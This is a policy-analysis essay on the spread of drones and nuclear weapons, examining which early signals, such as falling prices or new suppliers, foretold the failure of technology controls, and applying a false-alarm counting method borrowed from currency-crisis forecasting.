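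Six non-state groups carried out at least one drone attack in 2018, and 91 did so in 2023, according to Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*. The number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40. Better reporting of attacks may explain some of the increase, but reporting would have had to change greatly to produce the fifteenfold rise in non-state groups. A group that attacked once also counts the same as one that attacked every day.

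Chávez and Swed, in *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, examined 998 armed groups from 1995 to 2019. Links to other groups were the strongest predictor that a group would start using drones. Iranian sponsorship, a high rate of attacks and involvement in the drug trade also predicted drone use. Almost anyone could buy the hardware, so the importance of links between groups suggests that knowing how to use it was scarcer. One group's first successful drone attack may therefore be a useful sign that its allies will start using drones too.

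Armies in Ukraine use drones as ammunition. President Zelensky said in July 2026 that the country was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). People had doubted him when he first promised one million. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) reports 8 to 9 million first-person-view drones alone, which pilots steer through a live video feed. Ukraine makes far fewer larger drones. It was making about 300 long-range drones a day in August, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). That would be roughly 110,000 a year, or about 1% of the total.

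Outsiders can't easily check these figures, but procurement data are consistent with them. By October, deliveries through Ukraine's defence procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, and contracts were 5.5 times as high, according to *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026). Contracts come before deliveries, so they are the better leading indicator of output.

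### Owning a drone and using it well

In 2016 most of this had not happened, and some scholars thought it would not happen soon. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) challenged the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily in a globalised economy. It argued that advanced drones are hard to design and manufacture without an experienced industry, and of little use without trained crews, intelligence analysts, communications and bases. It concluded that fears about the spread of drone warfare were "significantly exaggerated".

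The manufacturing half of the argument has held up well for large drones. India worked on an armed drone for more than a decade before ending the project in January 2024. Indonesia cancelled its project after at least seven years, and Taiwan's drone has crashed repeatedly in testing. But countries can also buy drones, and Turkey, which was not yet an important exporter in 2016, became the largest within about five years.

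The second half, about organisation, explains many disappointing purchases. Iraq received between four and eight Chinese CH-4s in 2015, and by 2019 only one was working, according to an American military report. Jordan was unhappy with its six and put them up for sale. Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan may have bought theirs for prestige. At the end of 2023, 43 states had armed drones, but Drone Wars UK knew of only 15 that had used them for strikes at home and 12 for strikes abroad. At least 16 owners were therefore not known to have used them for strikes, some of them, such as Poland, because they were at peace.

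However, buyers can hire contractors to provide much of the organisation they lack. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and was using them in a war with Armenia that autumn, so soon that Turkish contractors may have flown them. Azerbaijan destroyed about $1 billion worth of Armenian equipment in that war. Contractors probably also operate the Libyan National Army's drones. Human rights groups and local media have documented serious civilian casualties from strikes by 11 of the 17 African states with armed drones, which shows that a state can use drones lethally without using them well.

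There is also evidence that newer owners of armed drones benefit from them. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2022) studied 18 countries and found that armed drone programmes were associated with significant reductions in terrorism. The study compared countries and years statistically, but governments that buy drones may step up other security measures at the same time, which could explain some of the reduction.

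Sceptics of drones have been mostly right about how they fare against opponents with air defences. Ukraine's TB2s struck Russian columns early in the 2022 invasion but had nearly vanished from the front by late summer. The United States has lost more than 70 Predators and Reapers to the Houthis and Iran, according to Small Wars Journal, although both have limited air defences. These losses fit the forecast by Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that drones would rarely win wars between states, because air defences can shoot them down.

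The 2016 argument is weakest for small drones, which avoided the manufacturing problem. Only about a tenth of the companies now making drones in Ukraine worked in that or a related field before 2022, according to IISS's *UAVs* (2026). Organisation still matters, though. IISS attributes the mass use of drones partly to Russia and Ukraine's ability to buy, produce and deploy them, and notes that drone pilots complain of low hit rates, bad weather and jamming. An armed group with 50 quadcopters has the same kind of hardware as the Ukrainian army but lacks the network that finds targets and replaces losses.

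### Which signal came first

For large drones, the useful early signal was a second supplier willing to sell to customers the first had refused. Saudi Arabia ordered Chinese drones in 2014, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates had them in 2015, and Jordan followed in 2016. The United States could detect this without spies because it knew which customers it had refused and could watch what they bought. The signal came five or six years before the first reinterpretation of the rules and before most of the 54 current owners of armed drones had acquired them.

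There was similar warning of Turkey's entry into the export market. The Turkish army received its first TB2s in March 2016 and used them in combat by September. Qatar ordered some in 2018, and large-scale exports began around 2021. Domestic adoption thus preceded the first export order by about two years and large-scale exports by about five.

The number of producers was a worse indicator. Lawfare's *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones* noted that, besides the United States, only Israel, China and perhaps Iran had built advanced armed drones, and concluded that proliferation was not rampant. This was accurate at the time, but one willing producer was enough to supply a dozen countries. The quality of the drones was also a misleading indicator. The Chinese drones that disappointed Iraq and Jordan might have failed a strict legal test of foreign availability, but their sale had already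 ended the American veto.

The value of such a warning depended on whether a government could act on it. In 2016 the Obama administration proposed common export standards, and 53 countries supported the idea. China never joined the discussions, which led nowhere, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The world may soon be awash in advanced, lethal drones*. By then, an agreement without China would mainly have bound countries that were already limiting their exports.

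Falling prices were the first indicator for small drones. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, began selling its ready-to-fly Phantom for several hundred dollars in 2013, about three years before Islamic State's bombing campaign. Observers could tell from the price that armed groups could afford a drone, but not which groups would turn it into a weapon. Lower prices also brought the civilian benefits, and few governments would have restricted a popular camera drone on that evidence.

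Non-state groups' use of armed drones came too late to warn anyone trying to keep the drones from them. But it was a leading indicator for armies, because it came at least five years before the full-scale war in Ukraine, which was enough time to develop and buy defences.

### Options that survived

Control over components has held up best, but China now has most of it. Mass production in Ukraine would probably be impossible without cheap motors, batteries and electronics from the world market, according to IISS. In August 2026 Beijing began reviewing exports of drones and key parts to the United States case by case (Xinhua, *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S*, 2026). In November it began requiring licences for items including autopilots and engines specially designed for drones (Xinhua, *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related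 items*, 2026). Ukraine welcomed the new rules, which cover parts that Russia uses in its Shahed attack drones, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026).

China also simplified exports of some items now common in civilian use (Chen, 2026, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*). This suggests that even the country with the most control over drone parts sees little point in restricting the most ordinary ones. Specialised engines and autopilots are easier to control because fewer companies make them and fewer hobbyists need them. Even so, Russia and Ukraine have both got around the controls by using intermediaries to get foreign parts and have started making more of their own.

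Sellers of large drones also keep some power over buyers after the sale. The United States can cut off spare parts and ammunition if a buyer breaks the conditions of the sale, and France once needed American permission to arm its Reapers. Turkey and China could do the same with their customers if they wanted to.

Remote identification makes a drone broadcast its identity and position by radio so that police can find the pilot. The United States has required it for most drones since 2023. Britain has tightened a simpler rule by lowering the drone weight at which pilots must hold a flier ID from 250 g to 100 g, according to *Drone incidents near UK military bases double year-on-year*. No-fly software goes further by preventing a drone from taking off in or entering a restricted area. It works only as long as the manufacturer is willing to keep it, and in January 2025 DJI replaced most of its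 automatic blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss.

All these measures work on careless owners of shop-bought drones. They do little against someone who builds a drone with open-source flight software and leaves out the restrictions. This gap matters more as domestic extremists take ideas from the battlefield, a trend that Paterson and Khalil (2026) describe in *The ungoverned sky*.

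Counter-drone defence doesn't depend on who made the drone. Britain gave its armed forces wider powers against drones after recorded incidents near military sites rose from 126 in 2024 to 266 in 2025, according to UNITED24 Media's *Drone incidents near UK military bases double as Britain expands shoot-down powers* (2026). Some of that rise may be due to guards watching the sky more closely. Defence is a form of what Toner calls adaptation, and it has to keep changing. In Ukraine, a new jamming method can prompt a technical response within days, and both sides now also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and have no radio link to jam.

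## False alarms and the nuclear case

Falling prices were an early sign that controls on encryption and small drones would fail, and Chinese sales were an early sign for large armed drones. But someone who studies only failures will always find signals that came before them, and the same signals may have been just as common where controls held. Nuclear weapons are a good test because the warning signs were strong in the early 1960s, yet few countries have the bomb today.

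### What officials expected

In March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Four countries then had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Kennedy replied that "unless we are successful" there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He added that as many as 25 nations might have the weapons in the 1970s.

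Kennedy's forecast came from a secret memo that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had sent him a month earlier, according to *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004). McNamara named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. He thought many more could follow because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five.

The actual number of nuclear-armed states was six in 1970, and seven in 1975 if India's 1974 test counts. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine today. Of McNamara's eight, China, Israel and India still have nuclear weapons, South Africa built six and later dismantled them, and Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on his list, also built nuclear weapons.

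American intelligence agencies had been just as worried a few years earlier. In 1957 they thought it nearly certain that more and more countries would get nuclear weapons over the next decade, according to the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005).

By June 1963 CIA analysts had become more cautious. Their *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) described the same falling barriers that alarmed Kennedy. Uranium was easier to get, more than a hundred reactors were running or under construction in countries without nuclear weapons, and a minimal weapons programme would cost only $140–180 million up to the first test. But the analysts thought political and military motives would matter more than wealth or skill. They correctly predicted that "there will not be a widespread proliferation"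 over the next ten years (quoted by the Wilson Center).

The estimate also gave the time that each of eight capable countries would need:

| Country | Estimated time from decision to first test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years | No weapons |
| Israel | 2–3 years | Built weapons |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | Secret research, no weapons |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | No weapons |
| India | 4–5 years | Tested in 1974 |
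| Italy | 5–6 years | No weapons |
| Japan | 5–6 years | No weapons |
| China | Already under way, test possible in 1964 | Tested in 1964 |

Canada could have gone from deciding to build a nuclear bomb to testing one faster than India could, but it never decided to build one. So an official who ranked countries by technical ability alone would have worried about the wrong ones.

Judging motives is better but not easy. In 1963 the analysts expected Israel to try for a weapon, but the next year's estimate predicted India's bomb and not Israel's (National Security Archive, *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*). Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, found persistent errors in forecasts made since the start of the Cold War, mostly toward pessimism.

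Forecasters can predict the spread of nuclear weapons to some extent, though. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists predicted nuclear proliferation better than generalists did, but they did no better on changes to national borders.

### The ability spread anyway

The evidence suggests that the early forecasts failed even though the technology was no harder to get than people had expected.

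The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the nuclear material. One way to get it is to spin uranium gas in a centrifuge, which separates the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs from the heavier, common one. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), fourteen countries had obtained centrifuges with minimal staff and equipment, and access to the technology had stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. The machines stayed much the same while countries' industrial skills improved.

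Similarly, most countries that gained the means to make bomb material did not build nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that 31 countries gained this capacity between 1939 and 2012, and that only 10 of them went on to build weapons.

Counts of countries with the capacity to build a nuclear bomb depend on what "capacity" means. Greenpeace claimed in 2005 that 35 to 40 countries could build one within months, a claim the political scientist Scott Sagan calls misleading. A country with a small enrichment laboratory may still be years away from a usable weapon. Even so, many more countries clearly gained the ability to build a bomb than built one.

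The window for keeping nuclear technology from determined states closed around the 1980s, if Kemp is right, but it remained possible to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small.

### Why so few countries built the bomb

*Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) attributes the limited spread of nuclear weapons to treaties, American promises to defend allies, and penalties, such as sanctions, for countries caught trying to acquire them. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear facilities.

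West Germany is good evidence for the effect of security guarantees. The 1963 estimate predicted that German interest in a national bomb would rise if Germans began to doubt that their allies would use nuclear weapons to defend them. The allies kept their commitment, and West Germany did not build a bomb. Guarantees can't explain why Sweden, which was neutral, didn't build one either.

Inspections probably helped too, but they have limits. India made its 1974 device in supposedly peaceful facilities, and American analysts afterward grew more pessimistic about the inspection system. Even so, civilian nuclear power has been a poor warning sign of a weapons program, as the title of *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) suggests. A country that depends on imported reactors and fuel has a lot to lose if others catch it building a bomb.

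Kemp's findings weaken the case for supplier controls. According to MIT News, existing policies would not have stopped the centrifuge programmes he studied. Controls may still have delayed some countries, and a delay gives diplomats more time to work.

Many countries did not want nuclear weapons enough to build them. Canada had "remained out by choice" by 1963, five years before there was a treaty to sign. In 1985 American analysts concluded that developing countries had weaker incentives to go nuclear than people once thought, and that the costs had risen. Some countries may also get part of the benefit of a bomb without building one. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence that countries able to build a bomb are less likely to be targets in military disputes, and Fuhrmann revisited the claim in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026). If they are right, the spread of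 this ability may reduce the demand for arsenals.

All these restraints act on governments, which have allies, trade and reputations to protect. They apply much less to a technology that one willing person or company can release to everyone, such as PGP or an open-weight AI model.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Economists face the same problem when they try to predict currency crises. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed a method that counts false alarms as well as crises that followed a warning. They set a threshold for each indicator, such as exports or the exchange rate, and treat crossing it as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months.

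Every observation then belongs in one of four boxes:

| | Crisis follows | No crisis follows |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A: hit | B: false alarm |
| No signal | C: miss | D: correct silence |

The hit rate is A/(A + C), the share of crises that had a warning. The false-alarm rate is B/(B + D), the share of calm periods that had one anyway. Dividing the second by the first gives the noise-to-signal ratio:

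noise-to-signal ratio = [B/(B + D)] ÷ [A/(A + C)]

A ratio of 0 means no false alarms. A ratio of 1 means the signal is as common before calm periods as before crises, so it carries no information. Kaminsky and colleagues choose thresholds that balance the risk of many false signals against the risk of missing many crises.

Here is an invented example for technology controls. Suppose historians examine 50 controls and ask whether the price of the technology halved in the five years before some date. In the next five years, 10 of the controls fail and 40 hold:

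| Invented data | Control failed | Control held |
|---|---|---|
| Price had halved | 8 | 16 |
| Price had not halved | 2 | 24 |

The hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 40%, so the ratio is 0.5. Falling prices are therefore informative, but only 8 of the 24 alarms, or one in three, came before a failure. Even if a government could reliably prevent failures, it should act on such an alarm only when acting costs less than a third of the loss from a failure.

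If prices had halved in 32 of the 40 controls that held, the false-alarm rate would be 80% and the ratio would be 1, so the indicator would be useless. A historian who studied only the ten failures would see no difference, because the left-hand column would be the same.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which countries are included in the comparison. For example, the capacity to build a bomb could be used as a signal that a country will build one. All ten countries that acquired weapons had the capacity, so the hit rate is 100%. Of the roughly 185 countries that never acquired weapons, 21 had the capacity, so the false-alarm rate is 11%. The ratio of the false-alarm rate to the hit rate is therefore 0.11, which looks excellent, but most of those 185 countries never had a serious nuclear programme. If only the 31 countries that could have built a bomb are counted, the signal is present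 in every case and the ratio is 1. The signal therefore cannot be used to distinguish India, which built a bomb, from Canada, which did not.

Economists who try to predict financial crises have far more data than historians of technology, but their results are mixed. Kaminsky (2000) studied 102 financial crises in 20 countries and tested her indicators on data she had not used to build them. In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, Edison found that the method anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well but had several weaknesses. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, her later work found that the method gave many false alarms and could not predict exact timing.

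### The indicators compared across five cases

The table below applies the same idea to the technologies with a long enough history. "Late" means a coincident or lagging indicator, "false" means a false alarm, and "unknown" means the record is too thin to tell. Each column covers one governance option.

| Indicator | Encryption: limits on key length | Recombinant DNA: rules tied to grants | Armed drones: US veto over buyers | Small drones: denial to armed groups | Nuclear weapons: few armed states |
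|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling cost | Leading | Unknown | Late | Leading | False |
| Spread of skills | Unknown | False | Unknown | Late | False |
| New suppliers | Leading | False | Leading | Unknown | False |
| Number of products, users or capable states | Late | False | Late | Late | False |
| Commercial interest | Unknown | False | Late | Unknown | False |

Each indicator that gave early warning in one case gave a false alarm in another. Falling cost predicted the failure of 56-bit encryption but not the number of nuclear states. New suppliers ended the American veto over armed drones, but the grant-based rules for recombinant DNA survived the arrival of new biotechnology companies. Simple counts did worst, giving either a late warning or a false alarm in every case.

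Demand may explain the difference. Armed drones and strong encryption had buyers whom American suppliers had to turn away, whereas Canada and Italy had no unmet demand for a bomb. A falling price or a new supplier may therefore be a warning only when buyers are already waiting. This hypothesis came from these cases, so it needs testing on others.

Percentages calculated from the table are unreliable because one entry can reverse the result. Falling cost gave early warning in two of the three cases where control failed, a hit rate of 67%. It gave a false alarm in the only case with usable data where control held, a false-alarm rate of 100%. The false-alarm rate is 1.5 times the hit rate, which would make falling cost worse than useless as an indicator. If historians found that the cost of recombinant DNA work had stayed flat in the 1970s, the false-alarm rate would drop to 50%, or 0.75 times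 the hit rate, and falling cost would look informative.

The entries also depend on hindsight. Had the recombinant DNA column covered the voluntary pause of 1974, the spread of laboratories would count as a leading indicator, because that window did close. The cases are not a random sample either, since people write far more histories of dramatic failures and famous scares than of controls that quietly worked. The US government was the main regulator in most of these cases, so its habits may explain some of what looks like a property of the technology.

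### Warnings that defeat themselves

A signal can also look false because governments acted on it. Kennedy's forecast was conditional, and he gave it to explain why he wanted a test ban. That summer, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere. After China's first test, a presidential committee advised that "a major effort on our part has promise of success" in slowing or stopping the spread, according to the State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*. The NPT followed in 1968. Lavoy argues that President Johnson slowed the spread considerably by giving the problem higher priority. In 2014 the political scientist Nicholas Miller asked whether the fear of nuclear dominoes had been a "self-defeating prophecy".

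Suppose that in 6 of the 16 false alarms in the invented example, the control held only because a government responded to the signal. If no government had acted, 16 controls would have failed, 14 of them after a warning. The hit rate rises to 88%, the false-alarm rate falls to 29%, and the ratio of false-alarm rate to hit rate drops from 0.5 to 0.34. The chance that an ignored alarm ends in failure is then 58%, not 33%.

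But the same argument can excuse any bad forecast, since a forecaster can always say that the warning prevented the outcome. In *Oracles of Proliferation*, Pelopidas (2011) argues that American experts have long shared a "proliferation paradigm" that shapes how they see the nuclear past and future. Someone who assumes that countries naturally seek the bomb will conclude that every country without one was stopped from getting it.

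How far each country went helps show whether the alarm was false. Canada never started a weapons programme, so fears of a Canadian bomb were plainly a false alarm. Sweden's military, however, ran a secret weapons research programme in the 1950s and 1960s. Analysts predicted in the 1963 estimate that pressure on the Swedish government to decide would grow if nuclear weapons kept spreading and talks on a test ban or disarmament made no progress. The test ban came within weeks, and Sweden eventually gave up the option. That doesn't prove the treaty was the reason, but the analysts stated the condition before the outcome was known, which makes it better evidence than an explanation invented afterwards. Egypt also seems to have had real ambitions. It asked the Soviet Union and China for nuclear weapons, and both refused.

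Officials who issue a warning could make it easier to judge later by recording what they expect to happen if nobody acts, and by when. They should also consider how others will react to it. Sweden's case suggests that a prominent prediction that nuclear weapons will spread could push an undecided country towards building its own. Alarm can also lead to rash action. Before China's first nuclear test, some American officials considered attacking its nuclear facilities.

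If policy kept the number of nuclear states low, the old warnings could still come true when that policy weakens. The NPT review conference of May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, this time because of a deadlock over Iran (Mark Goodman, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026). More countries are considering enriching their own uranium, partly to avoid depending on Russian fuel, though RSIS (2026) cautions that this does not necessarily mean they want weapons. Signs that a country's people want weapons deserve more attention. A survey in Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026) found that most South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons, amid doubts about American protection.
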